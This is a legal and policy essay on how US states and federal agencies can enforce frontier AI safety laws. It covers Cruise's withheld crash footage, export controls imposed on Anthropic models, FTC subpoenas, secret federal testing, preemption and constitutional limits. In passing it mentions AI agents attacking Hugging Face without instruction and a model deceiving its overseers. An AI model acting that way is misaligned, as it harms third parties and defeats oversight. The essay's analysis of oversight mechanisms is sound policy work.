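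On the night of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged what had happened and tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the car's first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by the company found that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", that a bad internet connection had interfered with it in some meetings, and that nobody from Cruise had told the officials about the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to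 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the utilities commission suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

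The fines came later and were small.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, plus a corrective plan and extra reporting |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report |

The fines total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. The fines were too small to explain that decision. The suspension was a major cause, though Cruise was also losing billions of dollars and faced strong competition.

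The suspension worked because Cruise couldn't legally carry passengers without the permit. The DMV's rules already listed misrepresentation as a ground for suspension, so the agency could act in 22 days without suing or proving that anyone had meant to deceive it. Intent would have been hard to prove, since Cruise's law firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and didn't find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. Under a law like SB 53, Cruise might have relied on the good-faith exception, but it would also have had to show that leaving out the dragging was reasonable.

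The DMV had other advantages that AI regulators may lack. A video showed what the car had done, and another agency had seen the video. AI regulators may have no similar recording to check a misleading summary of a model's risks against, and the state may be the only government that receives the summary.

Neither the New York nor the Illinois office can suspend a developer's registration over a misleading risk report, so registration is no substitute for a permit like the DMV's. The suspension power in California's proposed ASSURE Act is closer to the one the DMV had.

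### The enforcement pyramid

Few regulators start with their harshest penalty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion, become tougher only if a company refuses to cooperate, and ease off if it then improves. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators should settle most cases that way.

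| Level | What California has for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Meetings and questions |
| Warning letter | A letter from the Attorney General |
| Civil penalty | $1 million per violation under SB 53, possibly much more under the Unfair Competition Law |
| Criminal penalty | Only general laws, such as those on fraud |
| Suspended license | Nothing |
| Revoked license | Nothing |

Severe penalties make milder measures more effective, because a company that knows the regulator could eventually shut it down has a reason to listen to a polite request. Starting with requests also avoids treating honest companies as criminals, which might make them hide problems. If a company is incompetent rather than dishonest, a suspension stops the harm even if no fine would change its behavior.

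Frontier AI suits this approach in some ways. The few companies involved have to deal with the same officials every quarter, so a company that misleads the state once can expect closer scrutiny for years. Officials can also get to know each company well enough to tell a careless mistake from a habit.

Fines, the middle of the pyramid, are weak against companies this wealthy. A $1 million fine that would deter a small factory is a minor expense for them, and they can afford to fight a larger one in court for years. Suspending a popular model, the top of the pyramid, is hard even where the law allows it, because it would hurt the model's customers and the company could threaten to move jobs elsewhere. With so few companies to regulate, officials also get few chances to show that they are willing to carry out a threat.

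The pyramid also depends on officials noticing when a company stops cooperating, but a careful developer with little to report and one that is hiding something could submit the same short, reassuring summary. Starting gently makes sense only if the first violation won't be catastrophic. When a model may be about to cause many deaths, officials need to be able to start near the top of the pyramid.

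Ayres and Braithwaite also described a system they called enforced self-regulation, which closely resembles SB 53. Each company writes its own rules, and the state punishes it for breaking them. Unlike SB 53, their system requires a regulator to approve the rules first and lets the regulator send weak ones back.

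## Federal agencies: referral, equivalence and preemption

A state office that can't test a model or stop its release may be able to get help by referring a case or report to a federal agency that can. Under federal equivalence, the state lets a developer follow a named federal rule instead of the state's own. Under preemption, federal law overrides the state's rule whether or not the state agrees.

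Suppose a developer reports a critical safety incident to California 30 days after discovering it, twice the time allowed. If California refers the report to the FBI, California's Attorney General can still sue over the delay. If California had accepted a federal reporting rule and the developer had chosen to follow it, the Attorney General could sue only if the developer had broken the federal rule. If Congress had preempted state incident-reporting laws, California couldn't sue over the delay.

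### What states may send and what they may accept

The table compares the clauses in California's act, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois text.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials may send to the federal government | Incident reports and employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
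| Risks to trade secrets and security | Officials must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| Duties that a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Whether the state has to recognize a qualifying rule | No | No | Yes |
| Conditions for recognition | Incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a purpose of assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same, plus substantially equivalent risk mitigation and independent audits |
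| Whether the state still gets incident reports | Not necessarily | Yes, at the same time as federal authorities | Not necessarily |

The California, New York and Illinois laws all permit state officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but none requires it. If a developer's quarterly summary suggested that an unreleased model could break into power companies' networks, New York could send the summary to a federal security agency. California and Illinois would have at best implicit authority to do the same.

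Any report New York passes on is also exempt from the state's public-records law. That exemption doesn't bind a federal agency, which must follow the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, so most of the sensitive material would probably stay private.

### Which agency can deal with which failure

A referral is useful only if the receiving agency has the power to act on the problem. No federal agency has general authority over frontier AI, so a state official has to refer each failure to an agency whose narrower authority covers it.

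| Failure | Agency | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's test result looks doubtful | CAISSI, the federal testing center formerly called CAISI | Test the model | Needs the developer's agreement |
| A dangerous model is available to foreigners | Commerce Department | Require an export license | Its power over access to a model is legally doubtful |
| A developer misleads the public about safety | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand records and testimony, and seek an order against the company | Usually can't fine a first offense |
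| Someone uses a model for hacking, or steals its weights | FBI | Investigate for a criminal prosecution | Prosecutors usually have to prove intent |
| A model finds a serious software flaw | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warn possible victims and coordinate repairs | Can't order a private developer to change its model |

Several of these agencies could have responded to the attack on Hugging Face. CISA could have helped warn other Artifactory users about the flaw in the software. The FBI could have investigated the break-in, but a prosecution would have been difficult. The main federal hacking law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization, and nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The FTC could have investigated whether OpenAI's public claims about its controls were true.

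President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the US Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, expressly including those where someone uses AI agents to access data unlawfully. This makes prosecutors more likely to take up a referral about a criminal who uses a model, but it doesn't change what they have to prove about a developer that lost control of one.

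### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, took the strongest federal action of 2026. On June 12 it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, without a license. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, according to Kahn (2026).

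About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. The company restored access on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

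The federal government got a developer to withdraw two popular models within a day and strengthen their safeguards within three weeks, which no state office can do. But the legal basis was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter to notify the company that it now needed a license for a particular export. According to Just Security, the government keeps these letters secret and normally uses them for dealings with specific parties who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. No earlier letter had been so broad. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

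Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the action extends laws on transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not a copy of the model. One theory is that foreign users might obtain controlled technical information in those answers. The Harvard Law Review points out that the answers don't exist until somebody asks, and that the department has said such potential access isn't a "release" of technology. The government could instead have tried to put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

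Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, as arguing that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". He thought the administration should ask Congress for a law on dangerous models. Anthropic's access came back before any court had ruled on the question.

A state should be careful about asking the Commerce Department for help. If California reported that a model's biology filters were weak, the department might do nothing, or it might force the company to withdraw the model from hospitals and businesses across the country. The state would have no say in the decision and might never see the department's letter to the company. Export controls also address only part of the problem, because a model that helps people build weapons is also dangerous when Americans use it.

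### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. The ban on unfair practices could therefore cover some dangerous conduct even if the company told the truth about it.

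In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which include much of the evidence a state office would want. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

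A subpoena isn't a finding that either company broke the law. Even if the FTC found a violation, it usually couldn't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It could obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each later breach. An order that required accurate safety claims and regular outside assessments might benefit the public more than a $1 million fine under a state AI law.

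A referral to the FTC, like a deception claim under state law, works better for a public system card than for a confidential internal-use summary.

Federal law also lets the FTC share confidential investigative records with a state law enforcement agency that promises to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. California's Attorney General could therefore ask for records from the FTC's investigation to use in his own case against OpenAI, though the FTC doesn't have to agree.

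### The federal testing framework

Before June, federal testing depended on agreements between companies and the Commerce Department. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research group, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024. It argues that the government can rely on this voluntary system instead of coercing companies. But the early agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include all the leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

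The June order added a second system, led by security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects government networks, uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval before release.

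Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order as the first federal one to have the government assess the security capabilities of advanced AI before problems occur. The law firm says participation might become an industry norm. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass the ordinary rulemaking process.

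Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. In July the administration cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary system into a licensing system in practice. The R Street Institute, which usually disagrees with that left-leaning group, likewise called the action against Fable the kind of mandatory approval system the order had disclaimed.

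The description is persuasive, at least for the summer of 2026, because a company that has just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw its products can't treat the government's requests as optional. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that the administration acted in secret, without clear authority from Congress, and could use the same power to punish companies it dislikes.

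The administration has refused to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it on August 7 and then sued under FOIA (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the White House's cyber office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

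The government claimed that three FOIA exemptions cover the framework itself: those for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. The claim that the framework is an internal document looks weak if officials gave it to AI companies. But the government needs only one valid exemption, and courts usually defer to officials on classified information.

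### Why information flows up and not back

A state can send an incident report to the federal government in a day, but it has no comparable way to get a federal test result. The June order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention state regulators. Elsewhere, the order treats states as organizations that need help defending their own computers. CISA is supposed to make it easier for them to get cybersecurity tools, which can include the covered models. A state might therefore get to use a model without learning how it performed on federal tests.

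Federal officials have some good reasons to withhold test results from states. A detailed account of how a model broke into a test network could help attackers. Companies hand over unreleased models on the promise of confidentiality, and many would hesitate if a state that could fine them might see the results. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorization commits a crime. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal collection of sensitive details about models could attract hackers, and every copy in a state office would add to that risk.

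The current administration also has a political reason not to share the results, since it opposes much of the state regulation they would support. The order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a state can't sue to make an agency share. A state can file a FOIA request, but Protect Democracy's experience suggests the request would fail.

### Whether a state can rely on a test it can't see

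If a developer tells a state office that federal experts have already reviewed its model, the office should first ask what those experts tested. The June order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it provides no evidence about biological weapons and little about loss of control. Its stated purpose is to decide which models need special handling, so a covered model is one with unusual cyber capabilities, not one that has passed a safety test. Under the order, the government has no formal power to withhold approval.

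Even a pass on a relevant test means little to someone who doesn't know how good the test is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. A secret test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If it detects 90% of dangerous ones, the chance that a model which passed is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

If it detects only 40% of them, the chance is

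(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

The official can't tell which figure is right without knowing how difficult the test was and how much effort the testers put in. If those details are secret, a pass might be good evidence of safety or hardly any.

The state could instead ask the developer for the result. The developer may know it, since the order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers. But an agreement with the government may forbid the developer to disclose it. SB 53 has a clause, missing from the New York and Illinois laws, under which the act doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer could argue that a confidentiality agreement on federal testing is such a contract. If that argument succeeded, California would lose part of a transparency report without Congress having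 passed any law.

Security clearances might help. The federal government already grants them to some state officials who work on terrorism and other threats. The offices that receive AI reports in California and Illinois are emergency and security agencies, so they are more likely than New York's financial regulator to employ such officials. An official with a clearance could read a classified result and judge whether a developer's report was plausible, but couldn't show the result to colleagues who lack a clearance or use it openly in court.

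A short certificate would be more practical. The federal center could tell the state which version of a model it tested, for which ability, on what date, with what level of access, and whether the result was consistent with the developer's public claim. This would not reveal the test questions or a working attack. The state could then close its inquiry, ask the developer for records, or look for another tester. No known agreement provides for such certificates. Without a certificate, state officials should treat a secret federal review as a step in the release process, not as evidence that the model is safe.

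### Accepting a federal rule in place of the state's

Federal equivalence would spare companies from reporting the same incident under several rules. A developer must first declare that it will follow a recognized federal rule, and complying with that rule then satisfies its state duty. If the developer doesn't comply, it violates state law and the state can fine it.

All three laws allow the state to recognize a federal law, regulation or "guidance document." If a federal agency published voluntary guidance on reporting AI incidents, a state could therefore make it enforceable against any developer that chose to follow it. In California, a developer that then failed to comply could owe $1 million, even though it would face no federal penalty.

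States currently have no federal standard for reporting AI incidents to recognize. None existed when Davis Polk reviewed New York's law after its signing in March. The June framework doesn't seem to qualify, because the order describes a system of access before release, not a duty to report incidents. Even if the secret document contained such a duty, a state couldn't confirm that it met the statutory conditions without reading it.

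The reporting duty in a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents isn't equivalent to the states'. The law calls for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours. Because it was written for victims of attacks, a developer whose model had deceived its overseers might have nothing to report under it.

If Congress or a federal agency creates a suitable rule and California recognizes it, the state could end up enforcing that rule without knowing which incidents had occurred. California's law specifically allows recognition of a federal rule that doesn't require any report to the state, and federal agencies rarely send information back to states. New York avoided this problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy of every federal incident report. California's Office of Emergency Services isn't obliged to recognize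 any federal rule, so it could refuse until the federal agency promised to share the reports.

Recognizing a federal rule would have a larger effect in Illinois, because the rule would replace the state's entire act, not only the part on incidents. The legislature therefore also made equivalent independent audits a condition of recognition. But the clause does not require copies, and the state "shall" recognize a rule that meets its conditions, so Illinois officials would have less room than California's to hold out for better terms.

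### The executive order against state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to limit what states can do. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states, and gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to list the state laws it considered onerous. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* predicted that the most comprehensive laws in Colorado and California would be likely targets. The order singled out laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a court could find that SB 53 is one of them.

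An executive order can't repeal a state law. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. The order could therefore threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds, but it did not by itself remove any of their enforcement powers.

States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed. No court is known to have blocked any of the three frontier AI laws. The threat of a lawsuit may still have made legislators more cautious, and it gave companies an argument for keeping each new law close to California's.

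The White House also asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, as part of legislative recommendations it published in March 2026. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, partly because the bill offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require outside verification of the largest developers twice a year and prevent states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts early to get comments, so the terms could change a great deal before a vote.

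The effect would depend on what counts as regulating development. Rules on how a company trains a model, assesses its risks before release or uses it internally would probably count. These rules include most of what California, New York and Illinois require in frameworks and internal-use summaries, and almost everything in California's proposals for emergency shutdowns and limits on self-improvement. Rules on what businesses do with a finished model might survive.

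It is unclear how the act would affect California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state is relying on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to businesses in general. But it complains of unsafe testing of an unreleased model, and testing is part of development. OpenAI could therefore argue that a court order changing its testing would amount to regulating development. Congress could settle this by stating that the act preserves laws that apply to businesses in general.

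Three years is also a long time in this field. If the act took effect in mid-2027, states couldn't return to the subject until mid-2030, and Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, might never happen. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed the states' computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The federal verification system would have to be operating long before most of those models arrived.

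### The Commerce Clause

States face some limits even if Congress does nothing. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

Crowell & Moring point out that the three AI laws reach practically any major developer in the world whose models are available in those states. A developer in Texas might object that California is regulating its work in Texas. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. Farmers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states.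 The Court rejected this rule and, by 5 to 4, upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit.

The farmers had conceded that the law didn't discriminate against other states. AI developers would probably have to make the same concession, since the laws treat companies equally wherever they are based and several of the largest are Californian.

A developer could still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep some form of this balancing test, while the other three thought that judges couldn't sensibly weigh higher pork prices against the suffering of pigs. Reporting and audit requirements would probably pass the test, because they cost a large company little compared with building a frontier model and most developers already do much of the work.

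An order to stop a model would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Court distinguished the pork law from an older Illinois law that let the state block corporate takeovers even when the buyers and sellers had no connection to Illinois. If California ordered a company to stop using an unreleased model in a Texas data center, the company could argue that the state was directly regulating conduct outside its borders. California would have a better case if some of the staff using the model worked in San Francisco, or if the model could attack computers in the state. An order that blocked only Californians' access would be the safest legally, but it would do little to protect a Los Angeles hospital from a model that could attack it from anywhere.

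### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products or services. A state usually needs a much stronger justification to force a company to express an opinion.

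Two recent California cases show how this could affect AI reports. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a law that required online businesses to write reports on how their products might harm children and submit those reports to the Attorney General on request. The court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were confidential, because it made companies give opinions about potential harms. A month later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies report on how they defined and dealt with subjects such as hate speech and disinformation.

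A developer could compare its internal-use summary with the reports in *NetChoice*, since both concern possible future harm and go to the state in confidence. California could reasonably respond that the summary is closer to reporting facts, because SB 53 requires a company to describe the framework it chose and summarize assessments it actually made, without telling it what to assess or conclude. Incident dates and test scores are also factual. The law would be more vulnerable to challenge if officials issued rules requiring a company to give its opinion on whether its model was likely to cause a catastrophe.

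The state also has a stronger reason for asking, because nobody disputes that it may try to prevent a biological attack, while courts disagree about how to define hate speech. A court would still ask whether the state could get the same protection with less compelled speech, for example by testing the model itself.

The ban on false statements is mostly safe from First Amendment challenges when it applies to claims that persuade customers to buy a product, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. Test orders also carry little First Amendment risk, since they mainly require conduct. Orders that prevent a company from publishing a model's weights are riskier. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.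 Courts have long required systems for licensing speech to have clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge, and a state would lose little by adopting these protections for weights.

### What each limit would remove

The table shows how each limit would likely affect a state's enforcement options. The December executive order has no column because it does not remove any of those options by itself.

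| Option | Three-year ban on state laws about model development | Commerce Clause | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public test scores | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Requiring frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Mostly lost | Probably survives | Facts probably safe, opinions about risk less so |
| Issuing subpoenas | Survives for violations of other laws | Survives | Survives |
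| Ordering a new test | Probably lost for unreleased models | At risk if the company and the model have little connection to the state | Probably survives |
| Requiring safeguards or a shutdown | Probably lost for unreleased models | At risk if the order stops work in another state | At risk for bans on publishing weights |
| Fining developers under the AI laws | Lost along with the duties | Survives | Lost only if the underlying duty is invalid |
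| Suing under general consumer law | Depends on the exceptions Congress writes | Survives | Survives for misleading claims to customers |

The constitutional limits would mostly affect how a state writes its orders and reporting forms. Preemption could do much more damage because it could invalidate developers' duty to report, leaving the state with no reports to check.

### One national system or a floor that states can exceed

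Supporters of a single national system first point to the burden of complying with different state laws. Skadden describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, and deadlines for reporting incidents already differ. If 20 states passed laws with different definitions, a company's safety staff might spend more time filling out forms than responding to an incident.

This complaint is currently weaker than it sounds. The three states use "the same core regulatory template" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company can write one framework for all three and report every incident within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. The problem would become more serious if states began issuing orders about the models themselves. For example, one state could require a developer to keep detailed logs of users' conversations while another required it to delete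 them.

A better argument for federal control is that the dangers are national. An engineered virus could spread beyond California, and the best evidence about it may be in a classified laboratory. Federal agencies also have intelligence on foreign hackers and can negotiate with other governments. It is hard to defend having a small financial office in New York judge such risks with less information than the NSA has. A strict order from one large state could also affect users everywhere, including people who can't vote there.

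The states reply that there is no comparable federal law. The federal government currently has a secret framework, voluntary tests and an export power of doubtful legality. If Congress preempted the state laws before passing its own, the public could be left with neither. State laws also give some protection against political favoritism, because a president can pressure one company and spare another but can't easily control three state attorneys general.

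States can also produce evidence that Congress needs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can inform federal policy. Congress could likewise copy Illinois's audits if they catch serious problems, and other states could avoid them if they cost a lot and find little.

Many federal laws set a floor and let states go further. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's label didn't protect the manufacturer from a patient's state-law suit, partly because the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal rules. A floor works well for reports and safeguards, since a company can usually follow the stricter rule everywhere, but less well for shutdown orders, because one state's stricter decision could effectively apply to the whole country.

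The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. It generally prevents states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can ask for permission to set stricter ones, and other states can then copy them, so manufacturers face two sets of standards instead of 50. The arrangement has been politically fragile. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's permissions, and the state is challenging the revocations in court.

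For AI, Congress could set uniform definitions, forms and deadlines, and let only a federal agency order nationwide shutdowns, which it would have to justify to a judge. The Center for American Progress wants similar safeguards when the federal government restricts models, including mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. States could still sue over violations, as they can under the federal law on children's online privacy. Preemption should begin only when the federal duties take effect, so that companies always have at least one set of rules to follow. The same law could require the federal testing center to send its conclusions to the states.
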